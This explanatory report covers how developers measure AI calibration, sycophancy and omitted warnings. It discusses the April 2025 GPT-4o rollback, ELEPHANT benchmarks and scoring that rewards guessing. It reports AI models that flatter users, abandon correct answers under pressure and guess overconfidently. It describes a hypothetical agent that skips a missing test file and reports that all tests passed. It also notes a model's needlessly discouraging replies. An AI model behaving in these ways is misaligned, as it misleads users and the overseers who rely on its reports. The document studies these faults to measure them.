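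People who independently checked the extracted claims agreed with the grader on 75 percent of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This is some support for the grader, but OpenAI did not publish the grader's detection rate or false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the company can correct the results for the grader's mistakes.

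The check also measured accuracy rather than calibration, because it counted a false claim as an error whether the model had written "definitely" or "I may be wrong". To measure calibration, the developer would need a second judge to label how certain each claim sounded, and would then compare accuracy across the labels.

OpenAI used a similar method for later models. Aigazine, citing the GPT-5.2 system card, reports that 0.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The share of answers with at least one major error fell from 8.8 to 5.8 percent.

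The GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 reports a different test, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often because it made more claims per answer. Suppose an older model makes 20 claims per answer and gets 2 percent of them wrong, while a newer one makes 25 and gets 1.54 percent wrong. If errors are independent, 33 percent of the older model's answers and 32 percent of the newer model's will contain an error. A developer that reported only the error rate per claim would announce a large improvement that most users would not notice.

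OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only on conversations that users had flagged, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production. The test can be used to rank models on hard cases, but its results can't be added to the series that began in 2025. Like other user feedback, it also misses errors that nobody noticed, which probably include many false claims that sounded certain.

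The replay method of Williams and colleagues comes closest to forecasting calibration in ordinary traffic, because one of its categories is concealed uncertainty. In July 2026 OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty 10 percent less often than GPT-5.5. That change is small compared with the method's earlier error in this category, where the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 37 percent too high, although the newer comparison removes some of the error by simulating both models. OpenAI also used a lenient significance level of 0.1 and did not adjust it for the number of categories tested, so a few apparent changes could be due to chance.

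OpenAI describes the judge for the related category of fabricated facts as less precise. It also suspects that removing identifying details from GPT-5.5's conversations made some true statements look invented.

Companies publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures, though they describe their review as illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. Anthropic does assess something close to calibration. Its definition of honesty includes expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

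### How wrong labels imitate overconfidence

Suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated and that a fact-checker reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random. Of the answers given with 90 percent confidence, the share that appears right is

0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

The model now looks overconfident by 20 points at the higher confidence level. Answers given with 60 percent confidence appear right 55 percent of the time. With 600 answers at the higher level and 400 at the lower, the measured calibration error would be 0.14, more than twice that of the overconfident model in the first example. The distortion is greatest for the most confident answers because a larger share of them are right, so the fact-checker can wrongly reject more of them.

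People made some of the mistakes behind the disagreements in OpenAI's 75 percent agreement figure, so the grader was not necessarily wrong on a quarter of its labels. But its errors could still be frequent enough to cause this kind of distortion. If the developer knows the fact-checker's error rates, it can undo the distortion with the correction for judge error described earlier. It must measure those rates separately for confident and hesitant answers, because a fact-checker probably makes more mistakes on obscure subjects, where the model is also less sure.

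Label errors are often one-sided. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a program that checks for exact matches will mark a valid answer wrong if the reference list lacks that wording. If this happens to one right answer in ten, a model that is right 90 percent of the time will appear right 81 percent of the time. A judge that accepts plausible wrong answers makes the opposite mistake, which makes an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is.

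Faults in the confidence data can have the same effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an annotation tool that assigned a confidence of 1.0 to every label it read from older files. Anyone who analysed those files would have found extreme overconfidence caused entirely by the tool.

### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such answers to two stages of a model's development.

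The first is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers compare writing a valid statement with the task of sorting valid statements from plausible false ones, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and false plausible statements, and *δ* measures a weak kind of miscalibration in the model's text probabilities. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if all of that data was correct.

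Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If two models can each answer 600 questions on a 1,000-question test and have a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the rest correctly, the one that guesses would get about 640 right and 360 wrong. The one that abstains would get 600 right and none wrong, but would rank lower. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they end up favouring versions that guess.

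They propose fixing this by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so answering beats "I don't know" only when the model is more than 75 percent sure.

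Kalai and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026, with tests on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Such scores reveal overconfidence without asking the model for a percentage, and a developer could add questions with stated penalties to its weekly known-answer set.

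The same experiment supports the claim about incentives. The double-answer check described above cut errors sharply but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated, the check improved scores at every penalty. The result at a penalty of zero is less comparable, because there the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

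One reply to the argument is that a penalty for guessing does little about misconceptions, because a model that has learned a falsehood will give it high confidence. Another is that overconfidence has other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several, including human feedback that rewards confident answers whether or not they are right, and adds that model judges can make this worse. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not change those rewards.

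Developers also control their own training, so they need not wait for leaderboards to change. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained with a moderate reward for "I don't know" gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly the larger models. The release of gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA, suggests that a company can put out such a model under the present scoring rules.

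Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would keep the existing scores and report a calibration score beside each one, which they consider compatible with penalties. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how sure they want the model to be. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise, so calibration would still need to be measured in production traffic, even if the model scored well on questions that mention a penalty.

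Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for pretrained models. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Live in the Future therefore overstates the argument when it describes GPT-5.5's frequent guessing as structurally inevitable.

### Different topics and long answers

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the topics that matter most. Suppose a model answers 500 health questions and 500 recipe questions, all with 80 percent confidence. If 70 percent of the health answers and 90 percent of the recipe answers are right, the combined calibration error is zero, even though the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points on health questions.

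Measuring each topic separately takes many more labels. To estimate an accuracy of 80 percent to within five points, a developer needs about 250 labelled answers. Doing this for ten topics at three levels of certainty each would take about 7,400. A developer with a smaller budget could concentrate on the most confident answers in health, law and finance, where an error is likely to do the most harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises repeating the measurement whenever the subject area, the format of the answers or the model generation changes.

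Calibration is even harder to monitor in long answers, because they have no single confidence level and are rarely entirely right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe calibration for open-ended text as an unsolved problem with no agreed definition. One workable approach is to treat each claim as a separate answer. For public test questions that ask for long replies, OpenAI had o3 list the relevant claims in each reply, then check them in batches of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure. A second judge could record how certain each claim sounded.

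That judge would have to decide which statements a hedge covers. An answer may open with "I'm not a doctor, but" and continue with twelve unhedged statements. The model looks cautious if the judge applies the opening hedge to all twelve, and overconfident if the judge applies it to none. The developer should choose one rule, test it against what readers understand the answer to mean, and keep it the same across model versions.

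Counting all claims equally can also hide a serious error. In the St John's wort example, the chatbot might have made nine correct claims about the herb's history and its use for low mood, and one false claim that it is definitely safe. If it had sounded 90 percent sure of all ten, its calibration would have been perfect. A developer can give more weight to claims that users are likely to act on, but someone has to choose the weights. Until there is an agreed method, it is better to report accuracy on those claims separately than to combine everything into one score.

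## How can sycophancy be measured in real conversations?

Users' ratings are a poor measure of sycophancy, because many people like an answer that agrees with them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that its trial users had liked but that turned out to be sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the last stage of training, where the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

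The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Results were generally good on fixed sets of prompts and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. The company chose the good test results over the testers' unease and launched the update, which the software developer Simon Willison considers the biggest mistake in the affair.

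The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. It also said that ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users.

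OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B results are good.

### Why approval cannot serve as the alarm

User approval helped cause the fault through the new reward signal, then helped hide it through the A/B test. An experiment published in *Science* a year later, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this was not just bad luck. It recruited 2,405 people in the United States. About 1,600 imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. The other 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. In both groups, the responses either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done.

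Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would come back. The same replies made them more certain that they had been right (by 25 percent in the live chats) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 10 percent). When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those with a sycophantic adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. A developer that tracked only ratings and return visits would have mistaken the sycophantic adviser for an improvement.

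User complaints are still worth reading. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the rollout, and quickly reversed the update. But that update was conspicuously fawning. A model that favors the user's side more subtly may draw few complaints, since participants in the *Science* study often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

### Three separate measurements

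Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so a developer needs at least three metrics.

| Behaviour | Metric | What must not count |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | Share of correct answers abandoned after an objection without evidence, minus the share abandoned after a neutral follow-up | Correcting a mistake, or responding to good evidence |
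| Shifting toward a view the user has stated | Difference in support for an option when the user leans toward it and when the user leans against it | Adapting to facts about the user |
| Validating too much where no correct answer exists | Share of answers that endorse or praise the user, compared with how thoughtful people respond | Deserved praise and ordinary kindness |

A single combined score would hide differences between kinds of sycophancy. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, point out that two well-known tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement with users' factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation.

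### Dropping a correct answer

How often a model changes its answer after an objection is a poor measure of sycophancy, though easy to count, because some of the changes correct mistakes. Suppose users object to 1,000 answers and the model changes 400 of them. If 350 of the original answers were wrong and the model corrected 300 of those, it dropped only 100 of the 650 right ones, or about 15 percent. A model that dropped the same 100 right answers but corrected none of its mistakes would look much less sycophantic, with a change rate of 10 percent instead of 40. Klem and Peters cite an earlier study in which models gave up their first answer for the user's in 58.2 percent of cases, an overall figure that includes cases where the user was right.

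These cases are hard to separate in real conversations because users object more often to wrong answers and often give a reason. A developer can separate them better with a *matched replay*, which involves taking a conversation up to an answer known to be correct and having the model continue it several times, changing only the user's next message.

- A neutral follow-up asks the model to state its conclusion again.
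- A bare objection tells the model that it is wrong, without a reason.
- A misleading objection adds a weak or false reason.
- In a fourth version, the user supplies good evidence for a different answer.

Suppose the model abandons the correct answer in 2 percent of 1,000 neutral replays and 14 percent of 1,000 replays with a bare objection. The objection then raises the rate of abandonment by about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 2.3 points.

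The neutral version matters because a model's answers vary even without pressure. Klem and Peters put the same personal dilemmas to four consumer chatbots three times each, in fresh conversations. A judge gave all three answers the same label in only 75.8 percent of cases. Without the neutral version, a developer would count some of that ordinary variation as giving in to pressure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that tests that simply ask "Are you sure?" do not distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness.

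The version with good evidence is needed because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on bare objections but be useless to anyone who had a correction to make. Suppose the chatbot had warned the woman that St John's wort could stop her pill from working. The chatbot should keep the warning if she replied that herbs are natural and can't do that, but withdraw it if she replied that she had stopped taking the pill in March and now used a copper coil, which contains no hormones.

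To apply this rule, the judge needs to assess the user's message before seeing the model's reply. It can check whether the message contains a fact, source or calculation that would lead a competent person to revise the answer. If the judge reads the reply first, a concession such as "great point" could make a poor argument look better than it is.

### Shifting toward a stated view

A model can tilt its advice toward what the user seems to prefer even when a developer can't mark any answer as correct. For example, someone might ask whether to take a job in another city and mention that they are leaning toward accepting. In real conversations, people who lean that way probably have better offers than people who don't, so a model that often agrees with them may be responding to the facts of the offer rather than to their preference.

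The developer can replay the same message with the user's leaning reversed and again with it removed, keeping the facts fixed. A judge then counts the considerations for and against in each answer. If 70 percent of the considerations favour accepting a job when the user leans toward it, and 45 percent do when the user leans against it, the gap is 25 percentage points. If the figure is 60 percent with no leaning, the answer shifts 10 points toward accepting when the user wants the job and 15 points toward declining when the user doesn't.

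*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses paired openings of this sort, with two leanings for each of 30 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, rated how much each model agreed with and flattered the user. Across models, the paper found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time on either rating.

Users have come up with similar checks themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes one user who posed as a different person to see whether ChatGPT's reply would change, and others who noticed that its position depended on how they framed the question.

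The reversed message must change only the user's opinion. If it also changes the user's age, savings or profession, a different answer may be good advice for a different person. Batzner and colleagues warn that, for this reason, tests using invented user profiles can confuse sycophancy with personalisation. The same caution applies to tests of memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement when a profile preceded the question, but a developer repeating that test would have to decide which profile details should change the answer.

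### Excessive validation and the ELEPHANT framework

In many personal conversations, the user makes no claim that could be right or wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether they were wrong to leave their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. GPT-4o told them they were not at fault and called their intention to clean up commendable, a reply in which a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

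The paper defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's *face* too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding a challenge that the situation calls for. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the positive image of oneself that a person tries to keep up in company. The paper's test framework, ELEPHANT, uses a judge to look for specific behaviours of this kind. Because nobody can establish a correct answer to most of the questions, it compares the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions.

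| Behaviour | Eight models, average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking differently | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

For moral questions, the framework uses a Reddit forum called Am I the Asshole, where readers vote on who was at fault in a dispute. On average, the models cleared the user in 42 percent of the cases where readers had blamed the user. The 2026 *Science* study found 51 percent with 11 models and a somewhat different measure. It also found that models endorsed 47 percent of statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

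That study also reports that, on general requests for advice, models endorsed the user's action "48% more than humans". This appears to mean 48 percentage points, because the chart shows each model's difference from a human rate of 39 percent. The models' rate would then be about 87 percent. The figure is easy to misread as a relative increase, which would give 58 percent.

A newer version of ELEPHANT adds a test that needs no human baseline. It presents the same dispute twice, once from each side, and makes the model say each time whether the person asking was at fault. A model that tells both people they were not at fault is siding with whoever is asking. The forced choice is crude, since sometimes nobody is much to blame, but the test needs no judge to interpret the tone of an answer. It was also the most consistent of the measures that Klem and Peters repeated, with the same result in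 all three runs for 91.4 percent of disputes.

Most studies test models through the API, while the public uses an app or website where the developer adds extra instructions. Klem and Peters compared the two by giving four models the same prompts through both routes and pooling the four ELEPHANT measures.

| Model | Through the API | In the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
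| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek's lower figure in the product comes from the two-sided disputes, where it cleared both parties 43.0 percent of the time in the product and 82.3 percent through the API. The study can't show which instruction or feature caused any of these differences. A developer that replays conversations to measure sycophancy should therefore run them with the live product's full system prompt and settings. A result from the bare model could be off by 20 points or more in either direction.

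### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

The largest published measurement from production traffic is Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance. Of the 1 million conversations sampled, 639,000 remained, and about 38,000 of those (6 percent) came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. A judge then assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise that matched the merit of the user's ideas, and spoke frankly.

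The judge found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they accounted for the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12 percent of guidance conversations, so the published rates imply about 1,100 sycophantic conversations on that topic, a third of all the sycophantic ones. In some, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and in others it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

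These rates apply only to the 38,000 conversations that Anthropic checked for sycophancy, not to all of Claude's traffic. Nine percent of 38,000 is about 3,400 conversations, or roughly 0.5 percent of the 639,000 in the sample. The rest of the sample may also include a good deal of sycophancy, for example in feedback on essays or business plans.

The sycophancy rate was 18 percent in conversations where users pushed back and 9 percent where they did not. The two groups were not matched, so the difference does not show that pressure doubles sycophancy. People who push back may differ from other users in what they ask about and how one-sidedly they describe it. The judge's criteria could also produce part of the gap, because they include failing to hold a position under challenge, which Claude can do only when a user challenges it.

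Pushback also explains little of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Anthropic lists it as one of two causes because users pushed back in 21 percent of these conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent elsewhere. But if pushback raises the rate of sycophancy from 9 to 18 percent on every topic, the six-point difference in pushback would add only about half a percentage point. Most of the difference between 9 and 25 percent must come from something else, perhaps the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions.

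### Continuing a conversation that has already gone wrong

Anthropic used these findings to write synthetic relationship conversations for training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested the new models with a deliberately harsh kind of replay that it calls stress-testing.

Anthropic used a tool to search conversations that users had shared through the feedback button for cases in which an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic. It then gave the new model part of each conversation, with the old model's answers presented as the new model's own, and had it write the next reply. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so earlier sycophantic answers make a frank reply harder.

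Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview improved across the other topics. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its view when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat. In another conversation, a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

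Anthropic acknowledges that its judge may misclassify conversations and that Claude's users do not represent the general population. Many things changed between the model generations, so the company does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. The transcripts also do not show what people did with the advice.

The test is also limited because all of its conversations exposed weaknesses in older models. It can show that a new model has fewer of those weaknesses, but it could easily miss new ones. A developer could partly fix this by adding conversations in which the older model behaved well. Even then, the results would show how models recover from a bad start, not how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

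### What OpenAI reported for GPT-5

OpenAI published offline and live measurements of sycophancy when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a sycophantic reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent less often for paid users.

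The two results partly support each other, since gpt-5-main's offline sycophancy score was 64 percent lower than GPT-4o's. However, OpenAI also scored answers for sycophancy during training and rewarded the model for less sycophantic ones. If the same judge did all the scoring, some of the improvement may reflect that judge's biases rather than a real drop in sycophancy.

The larger problem is that OpenAI gave no base rate for the live results. If 10 percent of GPT-4o's answers had been sycophantic, a fall of 69 percent would leave 31 sycophantic answers in every 1,000, a common fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users. If the old rate had been 0.5 percent, the same fall would leave between one and two, which would be fairly rare. Readers also cannot tell whether free or paid users now receive more sycophantic answers. The fall was larger for paid users, but they may have started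 from a higher rate.

Without the flag rates, outsiders also can't correct for false alarms. False alarms can make a fall in sycophancy look smaller than it was, as in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Do judges mistake warmth for sycophancy?

A kind answer can use the same words as a sycophantic one. Klem and Peters concede that some of ELEPHANT's measures may be too broad, since reassurance and gentle criticism are often appropriate. The measure of indirect language also counts hedging as sycophantic, though a well-calibrated model should hedge when it is unsure. Training a model to score well on that measure could make it overconfident.

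The risk is greatest on topics where people expect warmth. Anthropic's judge flagged 38 percent of conversations on spirituality. If it detects 80 percent of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, the true rate is 44 percent. If it still detects 80 percent but wrongly flags 30 percent of the others because it counts ordinary sympathy as sycophancy, the true rate is 16 percent. Anthropic has not published error rates for each topic, so either estimate could be right.

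There is good evidence that endorsement can be told apart from warmth. In one experiment in the *Science* study, participants read either an endorsement or a criticism, written in a warm or neutral tone. Endorsement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, while tone had no significant effect on either. A judge should therefore assess what an answer endorses rather than how friendly it sounds. A developer can check this by rewriting a few hundred answers in warmer and cooler styles with the same content. If the judge flags the warm versions more often, tone is affecting its verdicts.

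Warmth and sycophancy tend to occur together. Klem and Peters cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warmer can make them more sycophantic. A judge that detected only warmth might therefore agree quite well with human labels but still fail on a model that is warm and honest, or cold and sycophantic.

Batzner and colleagues object that sycophancy is supposed to mean seeking a person's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. They recommend calling the measured behavior "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" unless researchers have tested how people perceive it.

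Later work has answered part of this. Three people labelled 750 examples for ELEPHANT, and the judge matched their majority verdict more than 83 percent of the time on every measure. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbot conversations on 30 initial questionnaire items. Three widely used language models then applied the finished scale, and their ratings on every dimension distinguished chatbots that the researchers had made highly sycophantic from those they had not.

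Neither result is enough for monitoring. The ELEPHANT labellers were students and researchers who knew the project, and the judge had flagged half of their examples. At the 9 percent rate of sycophancy that Anthropic found, a judge that was wrong on 17 percent of answers would raise about two false flags for every true one. The scale's test used deliberately extreme chatbots, but most real answers fall between those extremes.

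The person receiving the answer is also probably not the right judge of whether it was sycophantic. The participants who called a flattering chatbot "objective" would have labelled its answers as sound. People outside the conversation can judge better, particularly if they also read an account from the other side of the dispute. Their labels would show whether the praise was deserved, though they would not measure perception in Batzner and colleagues' sense.

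### When a model becomes too cold

A developer that measures only excessive agreement may make its model needlessly harsh. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which Anthropic defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Staff who tried it before release also found it cooler and more reserved in personal conversations.

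Those scores come from about 2,900 sessions in which one model invented a situation and questioned Sonnet 5, and another model graded the results. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on the mix of invented situations and are useful mainly for comparing models. But the company switched to a new questioning model for this release, so the scores can't be compared with those it had published for Claude Mythos 5.

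A developer could have the same judge label both sycophantic and needlessly harsh replies in production traffic, then report the two rates together for each topic. If sycophancy in relationship conversations fell from 25 to 12 percent while needlessly harsh replies rose from 2 to 10 percent, the combined rate would fall by only about a fifth, from 27 to 22 percent.

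## What counts as an omitted caveat, and how common are they?

An omitted caveat is harder to judge than sycophancy because it leaves no text to assess. A developer has to decide what an answer should have contained before counting what is missing. Researchers have made that decision in very different ways. In studies of clinical notes, the results range from an omission in about one note in six to about 20 omissions in every note.

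### Three kinds of omission

A *dropped limit* is a limit on a finding that the source states and the summary leaves out. Suppose a trial finds that St John's wort relieved mild depression over six weeks in people who took no other medicines. The summary "St John's wort relieves depression" drops the severity, the duration and the restriction on other medicines. A checker can find all three by comparing the two texts.

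AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, make similar omissions. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The scribe's note kept the resulting advice but left out the diagnosis.

A *missing warning* is one that a competent adviser would have given but that isn't in any text the user supplied. The St John's wort reply, for example, left out an interaction. If the woman had pasted the herb's safety leaflet into the chat and asked for a summary, the same omission would have been a dropped limit and much easier to find.

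An *unreported obstacle* is a failed step or a missing file that an agent leaves out of its report. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to update a program and run all its tests. If the agent cannot find one of the test files, skips it and reports that the tests passed, the user may release a program that does not work. The agent's log records the failed attempt to open the file, so a checker can compare the log with the report.

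### Would it change what the user does?

Every answer leaves out true facts, most of which do not matter. An omitted fact is *material* if a reasonable person in the user's position would act differently after reading it, even if that only means asking a pharmacist first. Whether it is material depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how easily the user could avoid it. A warning about even a small chance of an unwanted pregnancy is material, because the user can easily call a pharmacist.

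The user's position includes what the user has said and what is common among people who ask the same question. St John's wort can make skin more sensitive to sunlight, which matters to someone who mentions a beach holiday but much less to most people in winter. If the woman had not mentioned the pill, the chatbot should still have asked what medicines she took or given a conditional warning, because many women who ask will be on the pill.

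A user's request for a short answer excuses missing background, but a material warning usually still fits. "Not with your pill, which may stop working" is eight words. A harder case is when the woman demands a yes or no on whether the herb is safe for her. Answering "yes" is then a material omission, even though it follows her instructions. Concise clinical notes can also properly leave out some facts from the consultation, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) concede in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

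A warning that the user already knows is not material. If the woman writes that she knows the herb weakens the pill and is also using condoms, repeating the warning would change nothing. The judge therefore needs the whole conversation, including any warning the chatbot gave earlier. A user's stated profession is weaker evidence of what they know. A nurse may not know about this interaction, and the warning adds only one sentence, so it is reasonable to count it as required.

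Boilerplate such as "I am not a doctor" or "consult a professional before taking supplements" usually fails the test. It would not have told the woman about any risk specific to her situation, and she had already said she would rather not bother her doctor. Leaving it out is not an omission, and a response that includes it still omits a caveat if it doesn't mention the interaction.

A warning can also be present but badly placed. The model reviewers in the scribe census counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, which explains 10 of 40 sampled cases where they rejected a reported omission. At least one widely used scheme counts a fact as missing unless it appears in the required section. Someone who reads "definitely safe" in the first paragraph of a chatbot's reply may never reach a warning in the ninth. A sensible rule is to count a warning only if a reasonable user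 would see it before acting.

### Why counting disclaimers misleads

Disclaimers are easy to count because a simple program can search every answer for phrases such as "consult your doctor". Suppose a developer compares two models on the same 1,000 questions about supplements, 100 of which require a warning about a specific interaction.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a general disclaimer | 900 | 300 |
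| Interaction warnings given where they mattered | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The new model omits 20 material warnings, compared with 60 for the old one, even though counting disclaimers makes it look far less careful. Counting disclaimers can also make a model look more careful than it is. If the developer added a standard disclaimer to every answer, the disclaimer rate would rise to 100 percent, but the woman would still not learn about her pill.

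Users who see the same disclaimer under every answer will probably stop reading it. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats, a drop in disclaimers could have meant that the update was working. A developer should report both how many material warnings a model omitted and how many unnecessary ones it gave, because a model could score perfectly on the first measure by adding every possible warning to every answer.

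### Can graders agree on what matters?

Whether an omission is material is a judgement, and graders often disagree. To build a test set of clinical notes with known omissions, Fox and colleagues had to grade how much each detail from a consultation mattered. Without written criteria, two leading models had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18, barely above chance. With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66. If the graders had been making a yes-or-no choice and each said yes half the time, those values would mean agreeing on 59 and 83 details out of 100.

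The rubric has three grades.

- *Critical* information would plausibly change clinical action or safety.
- *Supporting* information makes the record better without changing what happens next.
- *Peripheral* information has no plausible consequence.

Only the critical grade corresponds to materiality. For the woman's question, the herb's interaction with the pill is critical, while its use in ancient Greece is peripheral.

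The rubric may not explain all of the improvement. The models that graded without it were two generations of the same family and graded 171 details, while the models that used it came from different families and graded 683. The rubric also made the grades more severe than either model's own, so it changed the standard as well as making it more consistent.

Two doctors, one an author of the study and the other not involved in it, applied the rubric to findings from the scribe census. They gave the same grade in 25 of 32 cases and never differed by more than one grade, though one tended to grade higher and the other lower. A one-grade difference matters to a developer when it is between critical and supporting, because it determines whether the omission is counted. If 150 of 1,000 answers leave out something relevant, and one grader calls 60 of those omissions critical and another calls 30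 critical, the measured rate is either 6 or 3 percent.

People can also disagree often when they lack a shared rubric. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa. In an example from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, a model's answer about how engineers tested a microphone array left out the main test. Two people noticed a gap but described it differently. An expert on the array called the answer "accurate but incomplete" and also identified an error about the order of the tests, while a model developer noted only that it lacked detail and crucial information.

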